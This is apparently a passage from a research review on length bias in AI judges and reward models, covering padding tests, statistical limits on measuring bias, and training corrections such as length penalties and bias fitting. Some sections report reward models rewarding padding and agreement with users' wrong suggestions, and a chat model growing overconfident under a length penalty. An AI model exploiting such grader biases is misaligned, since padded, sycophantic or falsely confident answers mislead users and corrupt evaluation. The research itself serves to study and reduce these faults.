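The prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict and a reason. The step-by-step prompt made the judge analyse the answers first, and the combined prompt added a rubric and showed each pair in both orders. Under the last two prompts, every judge leaned towards the longer answer, including Claude Sonnet 4. The rubric may have contributed to the combined prompt's results, because its five criteria were accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Elaboration can seem to improve at least two of these, and concision was not among them.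 The rubric can't explain the step-by-step results, since that prompt didn't include one.

These prompts are also the ones a careful developer might choose. The combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, even as the model's preference moved towards longer answers. A change can therefore make a judge both more accurate overall and more favourable to padding.

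Soumik's scores are imprecise. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The rewriting also failed in 16 pairs, where the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. A judge that rejected every rewrite would therefore have chosen the longer answer in those pairs and scored only −0.36. The high scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to dismiss because both are above 0.36, the score of a judge that chose every rewrite. These two judges must sometimes have chosen an original because it was longer or for some other reason correlated with length.

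### What each score can detect

The judges could have been unfair despite the low correlations. If the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, a judge whose verdicts have no correlation with length chooses the longer answer in only 50, ten fewer than it should.

A judge can have a strong bias toward longer answers even if its scores barely correlate with length. This can happen when the shorter answers in the test happen to be better, because the bias cancels the credit they deserve.

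GPT-4o mini's apparent bias toward longer answers on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs with a known better answer, depends on the type of pair. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that on ordinary pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 55% of the time and the longer answer was correct 56% of the time, which doesn't suggest a bias. In one group of pairs, the benchmark's developers had made the worse answer superficially attractive. The judge chose the longer answer in 40% of these pairs, although the longer answer was correct in only 13%.

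GPT-4o mini's length bias shows up only when its choices are compared with the correct answers. If we looked only at how often it chose the longer answer, we would conclude that it favored length more on the ordinary pairs. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, so a judge could behave there much as GPT-4o mini did on those pairs.

The size of the 21 correlations is another reason for caution. Even if length and verdict were unrelated, chance would typically move a correlation based on 2,391 pairs about 0.02 above or below zero. All 21 values are positive and no more than about half that size. The judges saw the same pairs, so their values would tend to move together, but it is still surprising that all of them are so small.

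One possible cause is the way the verdicts were combined. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If an analysis pooled the two sets of verdicts without reversing the length difference for the swapped order, a preference for longer answers would almost cancel out. No direct evidence shows that this happened in Norman and colleagues' study, but the mistake is easy to make. Soumik had to correct a similar one, after an earlier analysis had treated an answer's position as if it showed which answer was longer. One sentence in Soumik's paper still describes a preference for concision in all five models, which the corrected tables contradict.

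Mikhailov and colleagues use people's choices, rather than zero, as the standard for a judge's preference for longer answers. If annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time and a judge does so 70% of the time, the judge's excess is 10 percentage points. This avoids counting a preference for useful detail as bias when people share it. But if people also reward padding, the comparison treats that as correct and may understate the judge's bias. The annotators had much more time than typical crowdworkers, which should make them less likely to use length as a shortcut.

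### Obvious filler and apparent substance

The results fit together better if judges now reject crude filler but still reward text that looks substantive. GPT-4o mini may have marked down obvious filler because it recognized it as useless, and rewarded authoritative clauses because they resembled information. GPT-4's resistance to repeated lists in 2023 also fits this hypothesis, as does Hu, Song and colleagues' 2024 finding that repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate.

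Judges also tend to prefer formatted answers. GPT-4o mini always preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content without them. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges in Soumik's study chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human figure is rough because the sample is so small, but the gap is wide for most of the judges. Padding often takes the form of extra sections with their own headings.

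In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied smaller changes. They had a language model rewrite 4,500 answers in several ways without changing the facts or reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B then scored every version from 1 to 10. The original answers averaged 5.84.

| Version of the answer | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.84 | – |
| Slightly longer, with added explanatory or transitional phrases | 6.00 | +0.16 |
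| Condensed | 5.24 | −0.60 |
| With a few scholarly terms added | 6.01 | +0.17 |

In one example, the original answer is that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. The longer version opens with "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that", and the scholarly version calls moss and trees "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", but neither phrase tells the reader anything useful.

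Six computer science graduate students compared 250 of the originals with versions rewritten for length, and another 250 with versions rewritten for tone. Their average ratings for overall quality were 2.94 for length and 2.97 for tone, on a scale where 3 means equally good. The judge therefore responded to differences that people considered unimportant. The scholarly terms had about the same effect as the extra phrases, which resembles the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models.

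Condensing an answer lowered its score nearly four times as much as lengthening it raised the score. If the condensed version is as good as the original, the 0.60 difference between them is also length bias, because the original only adds removable text. The benefit of extra words seems to shrink as an answer gets longer. A test that only adds words to full answers could therefore miss most of the bias, and a developer who trains a model to be concise could see the model's scores drop even if readers lose nothing.

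This result also shows a limit of the hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B slightly rewarded "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that", even though the phrase is closer to crude filler than to apparent substance. The hypothesis may describe more capable judges better than small ones. The effect ranged from 0.04 points on school mathematics to 0.32 on graduate-level science questions. School mathematics gives a judge more ways to check the answer directly, so style may matter less there, though the study didn't test this.

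Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether stronger judges are also misled by answers that only look substantive. They made sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements. Five answers in each set were entirely true, and the other 25 each had at least one false statement. The researchers added empty clauses to about half of the answers, chosen so that padding was almost unrelated to accuracy. Judges then compared the answers in pairs, with instructions to choose the more accurate and complete one.

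The next table shows results for seven of the 15 judges. The elaboration coefficient is positive if the judge tended to favour elaborated answers. The last column gives the share of the five fully true answers that placed in the top five when the researchers ranked answers by wins alone. Choosing five answers at random would find 17% of them on average.

| Judge | Elaboration coefficient | Fully true answers found |
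|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.78 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% |

Empty clauses led the weaker judges to pick longer answers with false statements over shorter, fully true ones, and more comparisons would not have fixed this. Seven of the 15 judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found every fully true answer. But some of these results come from only one to three sets of answers.

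A judge that picks every true answer might also still be biased, because its preference for elaboration may be too weak to outweigh a false statement but strong enough to decide between two equally accurate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient suggests such a preference. Training often involves choosing between equally accurate answers, especially on easy questions.

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the hypothesis, that some judges, especially cheaper ones, reward text that looks substantive. GPT-4o mini does this while rejecting obvious filler. It is less clear that this is a recent change, since GPT-4 showed something similar in 2023. We also can't say exactly which kinds of padding judges reward and which they reject, because the tests used repetition, empty clauses and general expansion, and none compared restated questions, stock caveats, unneeded definitions and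 closing summaries separately.

Unneeded definitions may be the hardest kind of padding for an AI judge to reject, because identifying them requires information about what the reader already knows. If judges reward text that seems substantive, they should be more likely to reward a needless definition than a closing summary.

### Padding the worse answer and the better one

Many tests pad only the worse of two answers and count how often the judge switches to it. This detects a judge that rewards padding but misses one that penalizes it, because the penalty only makes the judge more likely to choose the better answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore uses two tests of 500 pairs each, one that pads the worse answer and one that pads the better answer.

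A judge that rewards padding makes new mistakes in the first test, and a judge that punishes padding makes them in the second. GPT-4o mini's behaviour suggests that the same judge could fail either test, since elaborate clauses might draw it towards the worse answer and obvious filler might drive it away from the better one. Punishing filler, though it sounds desirable, is a fault if the judge rejects an answer that is still better than its rival with the filler counted against it.

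An AI judge sometimes changes its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the rate of these changes from the rate after they add padding. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when they add padding and 4% when they only repeat the prompt, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this excess is above 5 points.

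The design makes it quite difficult for padding to change a verdict. The judge is told to ignore length, and one answer is less clear and coherent than the other, though both reach the correct result. Padding therefore has to outweigh a difference in quality. A judge with a milder bias could pass both tests and still choose the padded answer when two answers are equally good.

Lukassen and colleagues ran these and ten other tests on seven AI judges that write text, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested eight typed decision models, which instead give a probability for each possible verdict. Developers may want to use these as judges because they cost much less. Each decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and as a group they were more biased than the 2026 judges that write text. Emotional tone affected the decision models more than any other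 feature. In most of the tests, the verdicts that changed were mainly ones the decision model had been unsure about, which is another reason to test padding on answers of nearly equal quality.

### Why comparisons alone can't reveal the bias

A natural way to measure a judge's bias is to collect many verdicts and estimate how much elaboration contributes to them. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved that this is impossible if each answer has its own unknown quality and exists in only one version. Leaving out the effect of the order in which the judge sees the answers, their model is

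$$P(a \succ b) = \text{logistic}\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's true quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is plain, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration. With $c = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In an invented example, a judge compares two plain answers, P and R, and one elaborated answer, Q. Over many comparisons, Q beats P 73% of the time, P beats R 73% of the time, and Q beats R 88% of the time. Each column of the table gives a different explanation for these results.

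| Answer | Quality if $c = 0$ | Quality if $c = 1$ | Quality if $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (plain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q (elaborated) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R (plain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the judge is fair and Q is the best answer. In the second, P and Q are equally good, and Q wins only because of the bias. In the third, Q is no better than R. But Q's quality and its bonus for elaboration add up to 2 in every column, so all three explanations predict the same percentages. A million more comparisons would measure those percentages more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

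The general proof works the same way. If we add any amount $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$, the changes cancel in every comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics isn't new, since statisticians have long known of similar problems in other fields. They argue that people who correct AI judges often present the result as a measurement when it depends on an assumption.

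To separate $\theta$ from $c$, a researcher can add a plain version of Q with the same content. The two versions have equal quality, so $\theta$ cancels when the judge compares them and only $c$ remains. $c$ is 1 if the judge chooses the elaborated version 73% of the time, and 0 if it chooses each version half the time.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked this by analysing verdicts from four open models twice, first treating the two versions of each answer as unrelated and then as equal in quality. When they treated the versions as unrelated, every value of $c$ they tried fitted the verdicts equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. When they treated them as equal, even the smallest sets, with eight answers in two versions each, were enough to rule out many values. Moving $c$ by up to one unit from its best estimate could make the verdicts about 49,000 times less probable.

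Without such pairs, a correction has to assume something about quality, usually that elaborated answers are, on average, no better or worse than plain ones. This was true by design for the answers about the Moon, and correcting the five most biased judges raised the share of fully true answers they found by 20 to 32 points. It was false for SummEval, a collection of news summaries in which people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the same method reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

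Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's style control give each model one overall strength rather than rating the quality of each answer. This makes it possible to estimate a coefficient for length, but only by assuming that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. The over-correction objection questions that assumption.

Where making two versions of each answer is impractical, Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest collecting a few trusted verdicts from people or a stronger judge. A developer would then correct the cheap judge only if its corrected verdicts matched the trusted ones at least as well as its original verdicts did. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. However, even with 40 trusted verdicts, it allowed only 59% of helpful corrections.

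Comparing two versions of a response also assumes that the text added to the longer one is worth nothing to the reader. If the longer version adds a definition that a beginner needs and an expert doesn't, the same coefficient could reflect fair credit when the reader is a beginner and length bias when the reader is an expert.

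## Training methods that stop rewarding length

To stop training from rewarding length, a developer can correct the grader's score, change the training formula or give the model shorter examples to imitate. Most of these methods measure length by counting tokens or characters, so they can shorten answers without specifically removing padding.

### Subtracting a penalty from the score

The simplest correction takes away a fixed amount for each unit of length:

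$$r' = r - \alpha |y|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests a penalty of 0.001 per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point.

In this invented example, a reward model scores a short and a long answer to each of two questions. The last two columns show how much higher the long answer scores.

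| Question | What the long answer adds | Extra characters | Lead before penalty | Lead after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | The city's history | 400 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| How do I jump-start a car? | The safe order for connecting the cables | 1,000 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

With the penalty, the short answer scores higher on both questions, which is right for the first and dangerous for the second. The short answer scores higher on the first question only if $\alpha$ is above 0.00075, but the long answer stays ahead on the second only if $\alpha$ is below 0.0006, so no single value works for both.

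The same paper used the penalty when choosing preference data for DPO training of Llama 3 8B. The trained model's answers averaged 1,571 characters, down from 2,193 when the same reward model chose the data without the penalty. The length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Because a length-controlled score can over-correct for length, these figures don't show whether the answers lost padding or useful detail.

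### Scoring quality and length separately

*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

$$r = r_Q + r_L$$

Both outputs use the same internal representation of the answer. Training pushes $r_L$ to follow length and $r_Q$ to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the chat model on $r_Q$ alone. Suppose a long answer gets 1.2 for quality and 0.8 for length, and a short one gets 1.5 and 0.1. The long answer's total is 0.4 higher, but its quality score is 0.3 lower, so discarding the length score reverses the ranking.

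*ODIN* reports that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But it can over-correct. In a 2025 study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Bu and colleagues found that two-output reward models failed more than twice as often as before on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.

### Changing the DPO formula

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the goal from which DPO's formula comes. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability of

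$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a new training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{logistic}\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their ordinary DPO scores. The new term attributes part of the rater's choice to length, so the model learns less from that choice.

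Park and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.01 for conversations. With that value, if two answers have equal DPO scores, the formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred when it is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and a 27% chance when it is 100 tokens shorter. The pair with the shorter chosen answer changes the model 2.7 times as strongly as the other pair.

Standard DPO can also limit length if the developer raises $\beta$, but this holds back every other change too. Park and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained with a lower $\beta$ and the length term. At similar average lengths, the models with the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge, and its preference for length can't explain much of that gain.

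Some length bias remained. According to Lamparth and colleagues, in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in DPO scores for the trained models' own answers.

Another method, SimPO, divides by length instead. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its score as

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

SimPO's reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences from DPO: SimPO divides by the answer's length, aims to put the chosen answer's reward ahead by at least a fixed margin, and doesn't use the starting model.

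If an answer's total log-probability isn't divided by its length, a long answer usually starts with a much lower score. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 200-token answer scores −200 and a 100-token answer −100. To score a long preferred answer above a short rejected one, training has to raise the long answer's probability a great deal, which can teach the model to favour long answers. In *SimPO*'s (2024) tests, removing the division hurt results more than removing any other part of the method, and the model's scores then rose much more strongly with length.

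Rewarding the average log-probability per token can still favor padding if the padding is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.0 per token, and a 50-token closing summary averages −0.4. Adding the summary raises the overall average to −0.8, although the reader learns nothing from it.

### Fitting the relation between length and reward

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores of a finished reward model. It treats each score as the sum of real quality and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias for one answer, it takes the answers closest to it in length and fits a line relating score to length, giving the nearest answers the most weight. It then refits the line with less weight on unusual scores. The line gives a typical score for that length, $\hat{r}(|y|)$, and the corrected score is

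$$r^* = r - \hat{r}(|y|)$$

If 300-word answers typically score 3.0 and 100-word answers 2.0, subtracting the typical score for each length leaves 0.2 for a 300-word answer that scored 3.2 and 0.5 for a 100-word answer that scored 2.5. The shorter answer therefore ranks higher.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, but this average can hide a trade-off. The intervention paper also tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. For one reward model, overall accuracy stayed at 71%, but accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the correct answer had the plainer style and fell from 88% to 60% when it had the more elaborate style.

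Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too high for long answers or too low for short ones.

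The reward model then trains further on a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat{r})|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks train in alternating runs of eight steps. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO training on pairs that each reward model labelled.

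| Reward model | Average tokens | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| Bias fitting | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% |

Answers became almost a third shorter and won more often, even without length control. This is better evidence that the method removed padding than a lower correlation would be, though it depends on GPT-4's judgment.

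The reward model's own accuracy is harder to interpret. Bias fitting raised its agreement with raters from 57% to 66% when they had chosen the shorter answer, but lowered it from 81% to 74% when they had chosen the longer one. Zhao and colleagues argue that this loss isn't a real decline, because a model that simply picked the longer answer would get all of those pairs right. But they acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers to some questions, and the labels don't show how many of the longer answers were better.

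Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group answers by length and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. They note that a reward model that ignored length would pass this test, but that passing doesn't prove it ignores length. For example, if the longer answers in the data were worse, a reward for padding could offset their lower quality and give every group similar scores.

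### Looking beyond the token count

*One Bias After Another* looks for a signal of verbosity inside the reward model. The researchers took the correct mathematics solutions from their padding test and subtracted the average internal activation for the concise versions from the average for the verbose ones, which gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ for each new answer:

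$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Before the change, a reward model from the research institute Allen AI scored concise correct solutions above wrong ones 81% of the time, but verbose correct solutions only 56% of the time. Afterward, the figures were 82% and 76%. Because each pair contained a concise and a verbose version of the same solution, this method targets padding more closely than a token count does. But the verbose versions also contained added explanation, some of which a student might need.

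The change also lowered the correlation between score and length on RewardBench from 0.61 to 0.07 for an older reward model that had favoured verbose solutions, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen AI model, which had marked them down. Reducing a bias can therefore raise the correlation, so zero isn't always the right target.

The intervention paper edits individual neurons. It finds those whose activity follows length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features, which are fewer than 2% of all neurons, and holds each at its median value. In one test with Llama 3 8B, the raw win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2% and the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%, so the method avoided the fixed penalty's trade-off. But answers got only slightly shorter, from an average of 2,368 characters to 2,345.

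*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the user's request from it. Off-topic text makes the reconstruction less accurate and lowers the score. The paper reports that answers didn't get longer during training with GRPO. The score could discourage irrelevant background, but it could also reward repeating the question, which would make reconstruction easier, and needless definitions, which are usually on topic.

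### Choosing concise training examples

A developer can also give the model concise examples to learn from. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (June 2026) tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It compared models trained on a public dataset with models trained on a version that the company had curated to be concise and correct. It measured the computing cost of each correct answer as

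$$\text{cost} = \frac{2N\bar{n}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of output tokens. The largest curated model wrote about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284. They had similar accuracy, 69.1% and 70.4%, but the curated model used one thirty-fifth as much computation per correct answer.

Much of that difference comes from Qwen3.5-4B writing out its reasoning, which isn't the same as padding. The models trained on the original public data are a fairer comparison, and the curated models were 17.6 percentage points more accurate than those at the same output length. Brevity can't explain that gain, so the curation must have improved the data in other ways too, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of concise examples.

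The benchmarks also score mainly whether the answer is right, so a bare number may pass even though a chat user might need the reason for it. Training on concise examples could therefore remove useful explanations along with padding, and these tests would not show the loss.

### A correction that works overall but fails on each question

Researchers often check a reward model corrected for length bias by pooling answers to many questions and measuring whether longer ones still score higher. But training methods such as best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same question. A correction can remove the overall correlation between length and score and still create a preference for longer or shorter answers within each question.

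The numbers in this table are invented. The correction subtracts 0.3 points per 100 words, which is the slope of the best-fitting line through all six answers.

| Question | Words | Original score | Subtracted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a word | 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Explain a word | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Explain a word | 300 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plan a holiday | 500 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
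| Plan a holiday | 600 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Plan a holiday | 700 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Before the correction, the overall correlation between length and score is 0.92, because holiday plans are longer and this reward model scores them higher. Within each question the correlation is zero, and the middle-length answer scores highest. After the correction, the overall correlation is zero, but within each question it is −0.93 and the shortest answer scores highest. The reward model had no bias toward longer answers to the same question, and the correction introduced a bias toward shorter ones.

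Post-hoc calibration, the published correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested, cut the average overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations within single AlpacaEval prompts, based on 64 answers to each. The last column shows results for the method from *One Bias After Another*.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Post-hoc calibration | Verbosity direction removed |
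|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

Calibration raised the average size of these correlations from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, it raised the average from 0.076 to 0.096, but there all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers. This could happen if harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores. Scores would then fall with length across all the answers, and the correction would add points for length.

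The practical harm was mostly small. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of the 64 answers before and after calibration, and compared the choices. The calibrated models' choices had length-controlled win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%, where 50% means no change. The worst result was in mathematics, where the share of the Allen AI model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

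Removing the verbosity direction improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, but the Allen AI model's fell to 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein led *One Bias After Another*, so they were partly comparing their own method with a competitor's. They used one calibration setting for all five reward models, and tuning it might have improved the results.

The bias-fitting method could have the same weakness, because it calculates its correlation over batches of training examples instead of over answers to one question. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test it.

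### Biases that remain after a length correction

If longer answers no longer earn higher rewards, a chat model may exploit another of the reward model's biases. *One Bias After Another* found several in all five reward models it tested, four of which were among the strongest available. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced how often the reward models preferred it to a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On questions they otherwise judged correctly, they favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. The position of the correct choice in a list and the writing styles of particular language models also affected scores.

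Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a chat model more confident and less accurate, perhaps because the model learned to leave out hedges, which add words and lower the reward model's score. They didn't measure hedging directly, so this is only a likely explanation. With half the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 188 tokens and trivia accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, though the accuracy drop was small enough to be chance.

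Removing an internal direction reduced the average penalty for uncertainty to less than two points in every reward model. The method worked much less well for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it cut a reward model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16%, but agreement with helpful suggestions also fell, from 57% to 16.8%. If useful detail and padding are as closely linked inside a reward model, removing one direction would lower the reward for both.

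The effect of a correction also depends on the chat model. Lamparth and colleagues vary only the starting model in their proof that a fixed test set can't show whether a correction worked. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction that worked on one model will work on another.

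### How to test for padding

A better test would compare each answer with two altered copies, one with padding added and one with a necessary step removed. Suppose a reward model prefers the padded copy to the original 70% of the time, and the original to the incomplete copy 90% of the time. A correction that changes these figures to 50% and 90% has removed the credit for padding, while one that changes them to 50% and 65% has also removed some of the credit for useful content.

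Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded answer loses. This could teach a model to tell padding from useful text more directly than a length penalty would, but the developer has to know which text is padding before making the pairs.

A reward model that passes still needs to be tested in use. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve found that the new answers were better but didn't check for a full set of other biases.

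Even those checks don't measure padding. To measure it, people who know the intended reader would have to mark the removable sentences in answers from before and after training, without being told which answers were which. They would also need to note anything necessary that the shorter answers left out.

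## Asking for short answers, and what brevity costs

Users can ask a model to write less, and developers who build products on it can also change a few settings. Some of these methods shorten an answer without removing its padding.

### Word limits, verbosity settings and token caps

A word limit, such as "write a 50-word summary", gives the model a target but requires it to track the length of its output. A general request such as "be concise" leaves the length to the model. Developers can also make the request depend on the question. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) cites the system prompt for Claude 3, which called for concise responses to very simple questions and thorough responses to complex ones.

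Some models have a verbosity setting, which works like a general request for a shorter or longer answer. OpenAI's help page on response length lists low, medium and high settings for its GPT-5 models, with medium as the default. The choice affects how much detail the model gives, but it isn't a hard limit on length. A separate setting controls how much hidden reasoning the model does before it answers.

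A token cap stops the model after a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence, but doesn't make it write more densely. Suppose a 200-token answer opens with 80 tokens of padding, and the cap is 120. The reader gets all of the padding but only a third of the useful text, so the share of padding rises from 40% to 67%.

Developers can also stop the model when it writes a particular string. OpenAI's example is "6.", which ends a numbered list after five items. The same setting would cut off an answer that mentioned $6.50.

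A token cap is safer when it backs up an instruction about length. OpenAI's help page pairs a request for a summary of about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens. The model can also plan better if it knows about the cap. In the February version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it would tell the model when a developer had set one. In one example, a user wants to rename the variables in a file that is too long for a cap of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI wanted the model to explain the problem, give the first part and offer to continue. It counted running out of tokens mid-message, refusing the task or abbreviating the code as violations.

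### How well models keep to a limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested models on 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with a maximum number of words. Three strong models first answered each prompt without a limit, and the length of the shortest answer became the limit. A tested answer lost automatically if it was too long. Otherwise, an AI judge compared it with that shortest answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and ignores ties.

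| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

The model that most often kept to the word limits gave the weakest answers. GPT-4 Turbo did well when it stayed within the limit, but it may have done so mainly on easier prompts, since it broke limits above 200 words especially often. A single extra word counted as a violation, so the percentages don't show how far answers ran over.

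The researchers then trained models to follow length limits, using altered preference data. If the chosen answer had 200 words and the rejected one had 100, they could add a 150-word limit to the prompt and mark the shorter answer as preferred. Unlike a length penalty, this doesn't teach the model that one length is always better. The trained models broke fewer limits and had higher win rates.

A model can obey a word limit and still give a useless answer. When someone asked for help with their handwriting in 20 words or less, one of the trained models replied only that it would be happy to help. With a limit of 40 words, it began with the same offer but added advice on practice, posture and grip.

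All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, as do those in a later study, Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). In that study, four large models were asked for only the final answer to a problem. Their replies still had a median of 57 tokens, although a number or a single letter would often have been enough. Zhang and colleagues' models also wrote more than they were asked for, particularly when they seemed uncertain.

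### A study in which brevity raised accuracy

Hakim mainly studied whether long answers make large models less accurate. He ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models, with up to 10 billion parameters, did better on average than large ones. Hakim then retested three small models and four large ones on those 115 problems, with and without a request for brevity, which set a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension.

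Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%. Their median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim checked the answers against known solutions, so a judge's preference for length can't have affected the result. On AlpacaEval, by contrast, asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise had more than halved its win rate.

The effect varied between benchmarks. In the table, a negative number means that the large models were ahead.

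| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead without a limit (points) | Small models' lead with brevity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| Science and technology exams | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| Easy science | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| Common sense | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The reversals in the paper's title come from the first two rows, which contain only 24 problems between them.

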